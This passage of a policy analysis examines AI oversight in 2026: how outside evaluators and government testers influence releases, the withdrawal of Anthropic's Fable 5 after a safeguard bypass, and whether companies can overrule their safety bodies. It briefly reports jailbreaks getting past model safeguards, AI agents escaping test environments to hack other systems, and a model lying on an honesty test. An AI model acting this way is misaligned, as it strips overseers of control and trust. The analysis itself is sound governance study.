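The evidence that evaluators have influenced what gets examined is better. Apollo published its four claims about scheming on October 1. Six weeks later, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo assess almost exactly those four. OpenAI may have liked the list because it was already working on safety cases, but Apollo still had a large part in deciding which questions OpenAI would have to answer.

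Even when evaluators get those answers, the company may not act on them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions about frontier development. Charnock and colleagues recommend that each developer make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the findings, then publish a list of the recommendations it will adopt and a plan for carrying them out. They also recommend that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body. The terms Transluce has described cover disputes about access, redactions and other conditions of the work, but don't require OpenAI to respond to the findings.

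Sending Transluce's full report to the SSC could make up for some of this. The report will give the committee an independent opinion on how good OpenAI's alignment tests are, which should help it judge the results that managers send it before later launches. Because the SSC can halt a release, Transluce would then have some influence over releases, even though it has no right to block one itself. But the SSC's members also need time to read the report and the confidence to act on it.

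### How dependence could soften a report

Evaluators need a company's permission to do this work, so the company can reward them with future access. Transluce hopes to begin a larger assessment at OpenAI in early 2027 but hasn't settled the details. Its pilot runs until about mid-January, so it may be writing up its findings while negotiating the next agreement. Transluce could recognize that a harsh report might make those negotiations harder, even without a threat from OpenAI.

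Evaluators can soften a report without writing anything false. They might choose a less sensitive question, drop a request that the company has refused, or describe a serious weakness as an opportunity for improvement. Readers would find this very hard to detect, because they can't compare the report with the one the evaluators would have written if they didn't need access again.

There is no direct evidence that Apollo, METR or Transluce has done this. METR complained in 2025 that it had relatively little time with OpenAI's models, and it later got more access, which counts against the idea that companies simply shut out their critics. But METR has also tended to conclude that the overall risk was low, which makes its criticisms easier for companies to accept. Outsiders also can't tell which organisations a company never invited because it expected a worse report from them.

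An evaluator funded by donations can risk offending a company more easily than one funded by fees, but it may still need the company's models to do research that donors want to support. In December 2024, Apollo Research (2024) was expanding its work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind while looking for philanthropists who would commit at least a million dollars a year. Fundraising was taking up a lot of its leaders' time.

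Goodfire's independence is harder to assess. Mowshowitz thinks its work resembles contract work for OpenAI, since its main audience is the company's researchers. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions rule out evaluators that have other significant commercial business with a company they evaluate. If OpenAI is a major customer, Goodfire may be better described as a supplier of safety research than as an independent check.

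Evaluators also have a reason to be candid. A company wants an outside opinion partly because other people will believe it, and they will stop believing an evaluator that always approves. An evaluator with a reputation for honesty is more useful to the company, even if some of its reports are critical. This incentive holds only if readers can tell when an evaluator is holding back or when the company is keeping things from it.

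Apollo and Transluce negotiated some protection here. Apollo considers its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the agreement. OpenAI can still refuse requests, but Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

That protection would be worth much less if the company could cancel the whole report. Charnock and colleagues mention that exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before publication, might persuade nervous companies to take part. Such clauses would also let companies suppress the reports that matter most. Charnock and colleagues also see a problem with relying on companies to volunteer, because a company that lets evaluators in risks bad publicity and legal trouble that a more secretive rival avoids.

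## How did governments go from asking for access to holding up releases?

Governments spent more than two years asking AI companies for early access to their models before one government forced models off the market. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and two weeks later OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. By then, UK AISI and CAISI, the institutes that test models for governments, had much better access than in early 2024, but there is little sign that their findings led to either decision.

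### Promises at Bletchley Park

In November 2023, the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. The agreement was voluntary and did not specify how much access testers would get or what would happen if they found a problem.

Companies soon raised those questions themselves. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2024 that they wanted to know how long UK AISI's tests would take and what would follow from the results. In April, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute some early access, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given any. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice. UK AISI's first results, published in May, covered five models that the public could already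 use.

### The 2024 agreements and joint tests

Access improved over the following months. Anthropic gave UK AISI a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before releasing the model in June 2024. In August, the US institute, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. These gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements didn't provide for publishing test results and didn't cover the other frontier developers.

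The two institutes then worked together on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and on OpenAI's o1, released in December. They tested both models' skills in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as Sonnet's safeguards. On a set of AI research tasks, where 100% meant matching the best human result, Sonnet averaged 57% and the best earlier model 48%. Of 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best earlier model.

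The US testers got around Sonnet's safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, which was the most awkward result for a developer. Anthropic released the model anyway. This broke no promise, because neither institute had a right to delay a release. The institutes said only that their testing time was limited. They published their report on Sonnet four weeks after its release and their report on o1 about two weeks after o1's.

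Both institutes were therefore at the "consulted" level on the scale of influence from the start of this report. They could persuade a company to fix something, but the company decided whether the fix had to come before launch.

### New names in 2025

In February 2025, the British government renamed UK AISI the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on crime and national security rather than subjects such as bias. The US institute became CAISI in June. FedScoop described the new name as a turn away from "safety" and towards rapid development, but said the institute's main role was largely unchanged. SSTI reported that its new mandate still included voluntary agreements with developers.

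Both institutes kept their access. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence of technical influence, but companies readily make one-day repairs, so it doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if the repair had taken two months.

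In 2026, many of the other leading developers agreed to the kind of testing that OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that favors keeping it voluntary. By November, CAISI had yet another name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main government contact for testing. It also gives the center, which is supposed to find fault with American models, the job of opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

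### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. President Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well models can hack and to design a voluntary framework for early access.

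Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a new model counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public might wait longer, since this first release would be limited to those partners. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that earlier drafts allowed 90 days, and that the shorter period was a compromise between officials concerned with national security and officials who opposed regulation.

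The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and codebreaking, decides which models are covered. The director must consult several officials named in the order, but none from NIST. The agencies had to consult NIST only on the testing process and the framework as a whole. CAISI was therefore no longer central to the system, even though it had the agreements with developers and nearly two years of experience testing their models.

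The order also covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the framework could miss dangers if developers declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short.

Under one clause, nothing in the order's section on the framework authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. This limited what officials could do under the order, but it didn't stop them from using other laws.

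### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against hacking and other misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it.

Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Export law can apply inside the country because sharing controlled technology with a foreign national there counts as an export. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

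The government never published the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes it as probably an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a license for something that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about selling chips to China, but it had never used one so broadly.

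The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly called the Treasury secretary, and the White House then asked the NSA to check the findings. The NSA concluded that users could get past the safeguards.

The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of what happened next. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A senior official quoted in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's response to the problem, saying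 that the response had damaged trust. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific reasons and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a minor flaw.

Their technical disagreement was about what the flaw proved. Amazon's researchers had used it to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same code, including Anthropic's much smaller Haiku 4.5. If so, the flaw hadn't given the researchers any ability that attackers didn't already have.

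The government worried that if one trick could get past the safeguards, another might give users the full hacking skills of Mythos 5, which no other public model had. Anthropic answered that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, despite thousands of hours of testing, but it admitted that somebody probably would eventually. The dispute was therefore about how much risk of a future failure was acceptable, and the government had no published standard for that.

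Anthropic's comparison with weaker models strongly suggests that Amazon's finding did little harm by itself. It is less clear evidence that the government was wrong to worry, because officials first heard about the flaw three days after the launch and couldn't know how quickly others would follow. But the government had time to find such flaws earlier, since its own testers and UK AISI had both worked on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

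Talks at the Commerce Department the following Monday did not end the ban, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026). Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also rejected harmless requests more often. On June 26, the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls completely on June 30, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

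The terms of the settlement may matter for longer than the 19 days without the model, because they gave officials a say in future models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited Anthropic's promises to report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. He kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke those promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic had also offered government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and safeguards, along with staff and computing power.

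### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but it instead began with a small group of partners and gave the government their names. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request, and Altman called it "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI, Altman and Axios, and treats the clearance as de facto government approval.

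No law or order is known to have required OpenAI to wait, and the framework wasn't due until August. But OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a rival's best model, so it had good reason not to treat a request as optional. That single use of power was enough for OpenAI to give way without a fight. This resembles the self-censorship that Aghion and Tirole describe inside organisations.

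It is still unclear what the government learned between June 26 and July 8. It didn't announce a test result or a new safeguard that explained the clearance. It may have found and resolved a serious problem, or officials may just have wanted time to look. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the episode as proof that a supposedly voluntary testing program was an involuntary system of prior approval.

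### Which office judged the models

Several parts of the US government were involved in the Fable 5 case, and the one with the most experience testing models did not have the most influence.

| Body | Role under the June order | Known part in the Fable 5 case |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Its cyber and science officials must be consulted | Asked the NSA to check Amazon's report, and asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model |
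| NSA | Its director decides which models are covered | Concluded that users could get past the safeguards |
| Commerce Department's export control office | None by name | Ordered the suspension, then lifted it after reassessing the risk |
| CAISI | None by name, though the agencies must consult its parent, NIST | Joined the talks in June and tested the old and new safeguards |

Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that was their view on June 12, the government acted despite it. But Anthropic doesn't say when CAISI tested the old safeguards, and it had an interest in reporting a favorable opinion. CAISI's work may have helped persuade the Commerce Department to lift the controls, but the parts of Lutnick's letter that Baran quotes and describes rely on Anthropic's promises and the department's own assessment.

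CAISI hasn't published an opinion, which makes its view harder to trace. In June, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the executive order. Gizmodo, which relayed the story, described a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about the reports (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). NIST's site lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which a Chinese company released in mid-June, so the pause either didn't cover Chinese models or didn't last.

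The institute also kept losing its leaders. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed out one director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, took over in April and resigned in July. This turnover weakens repeated delegation, because the institute can't promise much to developers or its own superiors when its director may be gone before the next big release.

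In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The change could help CAISI by getting its findings to decision-makers faster, but it would also make it easier for decision-makers to signal which findings they wanted. If the results also stay private, outsiders can't tell whether CAISI considered a release safe or officials approved it against CAISI's advice.

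UK AISI has avoided most of this turmoil, but its position is in some ways weaker. It helped test Fable 5 before launch but had no part in the decision to withdraw it. On its face, the order's ban on foreign nationals would also have applied to British testers.

### The secret framework and the White House Accord

The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret a month later, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* which models it covers, who may read it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, is a critic of the administration, but these are basic questions about any system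 of review.

The question about other governments matters especially to UK AISI, which depends on American companies for nearly all the models it tests. OpenAI gave it access to GPT-6 Astra around the time of the September release, so the framework can't have imposed a complete ban on such access. The framework might still require companies to get permission, or make UK AISI wait longer for access.

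Secrecy makes it impossible to tell how often the government has used the framework to hold up a release. OpenAI volunteered its plans for Astra and appears to have decided on the delay itself. If officials asked for changes to a later model and the company agreed, neither side would have to announce it. An autumn with no reported holdups could mean that the government had few concerns, or that companies had learned to deal with them in private.

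On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, and Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

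The accord relies on companies and their auditors to do much of the checking, which looks like a step back from June. But the government still has its export powers, and Lutnick still has the right to use them again. Companies can interpret their public promises for themselves, but the private process could still end in a sudden government order.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union started with a law instead. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The act doesn't require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so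 the Commission's questions can come after the release.

The act also connects technical advice to enforcement more clearly than the American system does. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model, and the Commission can respond with its own evaluation. The Commission doesn't have to agree with the panel, but the alert has legal status, unlike CAISI's opinion of Fable 5.

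The Commission may soon use its new powers for the first time against a leading developer. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked into other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both how they test and contain their models.

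Powers over the market may not suit these cases. OpenAI never meant to sell the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so blocking its sale would achieve nothing. Some lawyers also argue that the act's research exemption covers such tests, The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, the Commission could inspect a finished product in detail but would have little say over internal testing, where the known break-ins happened.

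### The case for government review

A company that releases a dangerous model keeps the revenue, while other people suffer much of the harm. Governments can take that harm into account, and may also have classified information about what hostile states and criminals can do. CAISI can use this information to test a model only if the rest of the government shares it, and private evaluators usually can't use it at all.

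Even Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases. On the day it lost Fable 5, it called for a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the June order created a sound structure for review and that its main failing was not making the review mandatory. Matthew Ferren, one of two experts asked by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), also considered the order a good start that needed stronger policy behind it.

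A mandatory system would also be fairer than a voluntary one, under which a cautious developer may wait 30 days while a less cautious rival launches. If the rival opts out, the government may not see its model before release.

### The case against it

Delaying a release can harm security as well as business. Baran reported that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected to the Fable 5 ban because it kept them from using the model to find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no frontier developer could release anything. That fairly describes the June standard as Anthropic understood it, though a published standard might have been much more lenient.

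Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Tech Policy Press argued that few foreign businesses would want to depend on a model that Washington could "unplug" overnight. That risk remains even if the government never blocks another release, because customers have now seen it block one.

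Critics on both the left and the right worry about favoritism. The James Madison Institute warned that officials could hold up models to win political concessions, such as changes to what a model says. The Center for American Progress pointed out that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when it restricted Fable 5. The restriction may have been justified, but officials kept their reasons secret, so outsiders couldn't check whether a friendlier company would have received the same treatment.

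Officials may also lack the expertise they need. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had failed to hire the necessary experts because they dismissed the risks for too long, and now had an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as quoted by PYMNTS. The turnover at CAISI supports his claim, though the NSA has many hacking experts.

Most of these objections are to secret, improvised review and would be much weaker against a public process with fixed deadlines. The worry about Chinese competition and the burden on legitimate users would remain, but both would be smaller if reviewers had to ask whether a model let people do anything they couldn't already do with its rivals. Anthropic answered that question through testing in about two weeks.

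The courts might have forced the government to be more careful. Before the June 12 order, another Just Security article predicted that judges would quickly block any permit system without a legal basis. But Anthropic complied the same day, and OpenAI accepted a request that it couldn't easily have challenged because there was no order to appeal. For a company about to launch a product, a few weeks of negotiation will usually do less harm than suing a government that can hold up its next one.

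The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a model, provided that the government discloses the restriction, courts can review it and Congress can overturn it. Full disclosure would be difficult because publishing a jailbreak would show attackers how to use it. But a judge could examine that evidence in private, and the government could still tell the public which body tested the model and whether that body recommended the restriction.

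## What stops a company from taking a safety body's power back?

A boss who promises to leave decisions to a subordinate keeps the formal right to decide and can overturn them, as Baker, Gibbons and Murphy argued in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999). The subordinate has at most informal authority, which lasts only while the boss gains more by keeping the promise than by breaking it. Most safety bodies inside AI companies are in the subordinate's position. The main exception is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whose right to halt a release rests on agreements with two attorneys general.

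In the economists' model, a subordinate looks for projects, and he looks harder if he expects his boss to approve what he finds. She is tempted to break her promise to approve his projects when he proposes one that is good for him and bad for her. If she breaks it, he stops believing her and stops making the extra effort.

A boss's temptation to block proposals also depends on whether she can tell which ones will hurt her. If she can't, she has little reason to block any particular one. Managers at an AI company usually know roughly what a delay will cost but not what it will prevent, so they will often be tempted to block it.

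### How a more valuable release can tip the balance

Suppose management would gain *G* by overruling the safety body on this release, after subtracting any harm it expects. Safety staff would then stop raising problems early, which would cost management *V* at every later release. With δ as the discount factor, management keeps its promise only if

*G* ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × *V*

In an invented example, δ is 0.9 and *V* is $10 million, so future trust is worth 9 × $10 million, or $90 million. The safety body asks for a four-week delay. If the model would earn $20 million a week, management would gain $80 million by refusing, so it accepts the delay. If the model would earn $25 million a week, the gain is $100 million, so management releases the model on time. The safety body has the same evidence and written powers in both cases.

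A general rise in the value of AI models wouldn't necessarily have this effect, because missed flaws would cost more too, and trust would be worth more. Refusing a delay becomes the better choice for management when one release is unusually valuable compared with later ones, perhaps because it would overtake a rival just before a stock market flotation. It can also be the better choice when managers expect the relationship to end soon. If δ fell to 0.8, trust would be worth only $40 million, and management would refuse even the first delay.

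An incident can have the opposite effect. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, probably reduced what OpenAI's managers could expect to gain from rushing Astra out.

A company can make the power it lends a safety body harder to take back by giving itself more to lose from overruling the body, or by moving the decision outside the company. Baker and colleagues studied divestiture, a form of the second option in which a boss can't overturn a business's decisions because she no longer owns it.

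### Who can change each arrangement, and who can enforce it

| Arrangement | Who can change it | How quickly | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company charter (OpenAI's duty to consider only its mission on safety) | The company, with the nonprofit's written approval for changes to the mission or to the nonprofit's special shares | The nonprofit must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before approving some changes | The nonprofit, which can remove directors, and the attorneys general |
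| Agreements with attorneys general (the SSC's right to halt a release) | OpenAI and the attorneys general | OpenAI must notify California before materially changing the SSC's authority | The attorneys general |
| Outside trustees (Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust) | Anthropic's board, for the trustees' powers under the company's safety framework | As soon as the board has consulted the trustees | The trustees, through their role in choosing directors |
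| Published policy (OpenAI's Preparedness Framework) | Management, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Immediately | The company's own board, or a state if its law covers the policy |
| Statute (California's SB 53) | The state legislature, though Congress could override it | Usually months | California's attorney general |

The agreements with the attorneys general are the hardest for management to undo, but the company has to notify California, which is a weaker check than needing its consent. The SSC's approval right also depends on an unpublished contract. If the company ignored that right, the nonprofit's directors would have to enforce it against the company's board. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, all but two of those directors also sit on that board.

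The attorneys general could step in if they found out that OpenAI had taken back the SSC's power. They can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, and OpenAI's leaders must meet them regularly, although Not For Private Gain found no public information about those meetings. The coalition also wants OpenAI to confirm that the SSC will keep its rights after the company's planned stock market listing.

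Anthropic's trustees have less protection from stockholders. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trustees' powers without their consent. The company's initial public offering in November 2026 may have changed those terms.

Published policies are the easiest to break. Gallagher gives an example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on one honesty test. A week later, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit didn't apply to coding models. No law then required the company to follow its framework, so the main penalty was bad publicity.

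### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 was the first of three state laws to give companies' safety policies legal force. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), it requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bans misleading statements about compliance. The frameworks must deal with catastrophic risks, meaning incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

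The table adds details from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The blank cell marks missing information.

| Law | Takes effect | Framework | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers must publish one and follow it | 15 days | Not required |
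| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Developers must publish one and follow it | 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two laws | | Every year, from 2028 |

These provisions mainly protect disclosure, and none of them gives a safety body the right to delay a release. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but that protection doesn't oblige anyone to act on an employee's warning about a model.

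The legal duty to follow a framework could indirectly protect a safety body's decisions. If a company's framework said it would never release a model without its safety committee's approval, releasing one over the committee's objection would break the law. But the company chooses what its framework says. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that under SB 53 "It’s totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

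The fines are also small. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act up to $1 million for a first violation. In the earlier example, a $1 million fine would raise the cost of overruling the safety body from $90 million to $91 million, so management would accept the delay for a model earning up to $22.75 million a week instead of $22.5 million. An official finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might do much more damage to its reputation.

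Illinois's audits could make such a finding more likely. An auditor could check, for instance, whether a safety group saw the test results before management approved a release. But Gallagher warns that audits achieve little if the company's rules are easy to satisfy.

### A dispute over OpenAI's older framework

The first public test of SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the company's first model with High cybersecurity capability under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing it without the required safeguards against a misaligned model, and argued that SB 53 had made those safeguards legally binding.

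OpenAI replied that the model needed the safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, which it couldn't. The company called its own wording "ambiguous". In the framework's table of capabilities, the list of required safeguards doesn't include this condition, but the risk description beside it mentions long-range autonomy. The critics' reading seems more natural, because a reader would expect a condition on a safeguard to appear next to it, but OpenAI's reading isn't absurd.

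OpenAI also cited the SAG's judgement that the model lacked this autonomy. The law had therefore made the SAG's opinion useful as a legal defence, which gives management a reason to keep consulting the group, but also to appoint members who will reach convenient conclusions.

California's attorney general wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. In July, after the Hugging Face incident, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly put these safeguards in place.

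### The two OpenAI frameworks compared

By then, OpenAI had published a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, as the official framework required by SB 53. It also covers the company's commitments under the European Union's code of practice for AI. The Preparedness Framework remains in use as a voluntary policy.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
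|---|---|---|
| Stopping development | OpenAI halts further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit halt, but a model "may" continue in development if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will use outside evaluators if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and they are available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| The SAG's role | Approves descriptions of possible threats, judges capabilities and safeguards, and recommends a decision | Makes recommendations that inform the case for accepting a risk |
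| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers AI agents that are much more capable than earlier ones | Covers some cases, for the risk that a model evades oversight |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |

The most important difference is over when to stop development. Both documents describe the top level of hacking ability in almost the same words, but only the older, voluntary policy requires a halt at that level. A model like Astra would therefore trigger a halt under the voluntary policy, while the legally binding document lets OpenAI judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

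The halt lasts only until OpenAI specifies what safeguards a Critical model needs, and management has the final say on those safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so OpenAI could change the halt as well.

The gap on outside testing is narrower, because OpenAI decides under both documents whether the testing happens.

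The SAG loses more under the newer framework. The Preparedness Framework lets it decide whether an unclear case falls within the policy, and lets employees ask for a summary of its recommendations. Managers who overrule the SAG therefore risk their own staff finding out, which gives them another reason not to take its power back. The newer framework has neither provision, though it refers readers to the older document for "additional detail" on how OpenAI makes release decisions. That reference isn't clearly a promise to follow the SAG's procedures, although a lawyer might argue that it makes them part of the binding framework.

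Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older one and doubts that OpenAI is committed to the parts left out. Gallagher makes a similar argument about Anthropic, which published a separate compliance framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. In both cases, critics object that only the weaker promises have legal force.

OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of its approach and includes practices beyond what the law requires. The newer document applies the relevant parts of the framework to specific legal duties. In it, OpenAI adds that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently and that only the newer one depends on legal thresholds for computing power.

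This is a reasonable explanation for having two documents. A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules will be careful about which rules it makes binding, and might not publish ambitious ones if it could be fined for breaking any of them. The newer framework also covers smaller disasters and adds two categories of risk, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI must show material changes to the SSC and publish its reasons within 30 days of the changes.

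But the critics are right that OpenAI could abandon the halt or ignore the SAG's findings without clearly breaching the framework that California enforces. SB 53 may even have encouraged this separation between the SAG and the framework, because it penalizes companies for breaking detailed promises but not for making vague ones.

OpenAI may have trouble following even the newer framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused the company in September 2026 of breaking SB 53 at least three times. The framework sorts risks into tiers, but OpenAI hadn't published a tier for GPT-5.6 or Astra in any category. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It may have a defence, because in the framework it promises to publish "details" of risk assessments but doesn't expressly promise to publish the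 tiers.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

The older framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

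These conditions should prevent two careful companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, since neither may drop to the other's level. But both could drop to just above the level of a third company that is much less careful. A safety body's power would then depend partly on the behavior of a company it has no influence over.

The clause also makes it easier to take power back from the SAG. A manager who overrules the group without an excuse damages trust, but one who invokes a published exception can say that the company is keeping its word. Anthropic has gone further by making both of its remaining duties to delay depend on its rivals.

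OpenAI may not need to invoke the exception to take rivals into account. Under the Preparedness Framework, the SAG is supposed to consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models whenever it reviews safeguards, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce this publicly. The newer framework has no clause on rivals, but its standard of acceptable risk is loose enough for OpenAI to consider them anyway.

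Rules that applied to every developer would weaken the case for such exceptions. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (October 2026), Londono welcomed an agreement between the White House and leading developers as a step towards a shared standard, but the agreement is voluntary.

OpenAI has also asked for binding rules. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company asked Congress the next month for national requirements, including independent assessment and mandatory evaluations of models before release. In March, by contrast, the White House had recommended overriding state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks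 nationally.

A mandatory evaluation could protect a decision to hold back a model if the law barred release after a failed test. Its effect on the companies' own safety bodies would depend on who judged the results. If the law relied on the SAG's findings, management could no longer overrule them freely. If a government agency judged the results instead, the SAG might have less to decide.

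## Which explanation fits the record best?

Incidents best explain the largest recent gains in safety bodies' influence, and competition best explains their clearest loss, Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause. The models of repeated delegation fit the record less well. Some episodes conflict with their first prediction, and the record is too short or too secret to test most of their other predictions.

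### The five predictions of the delegation models

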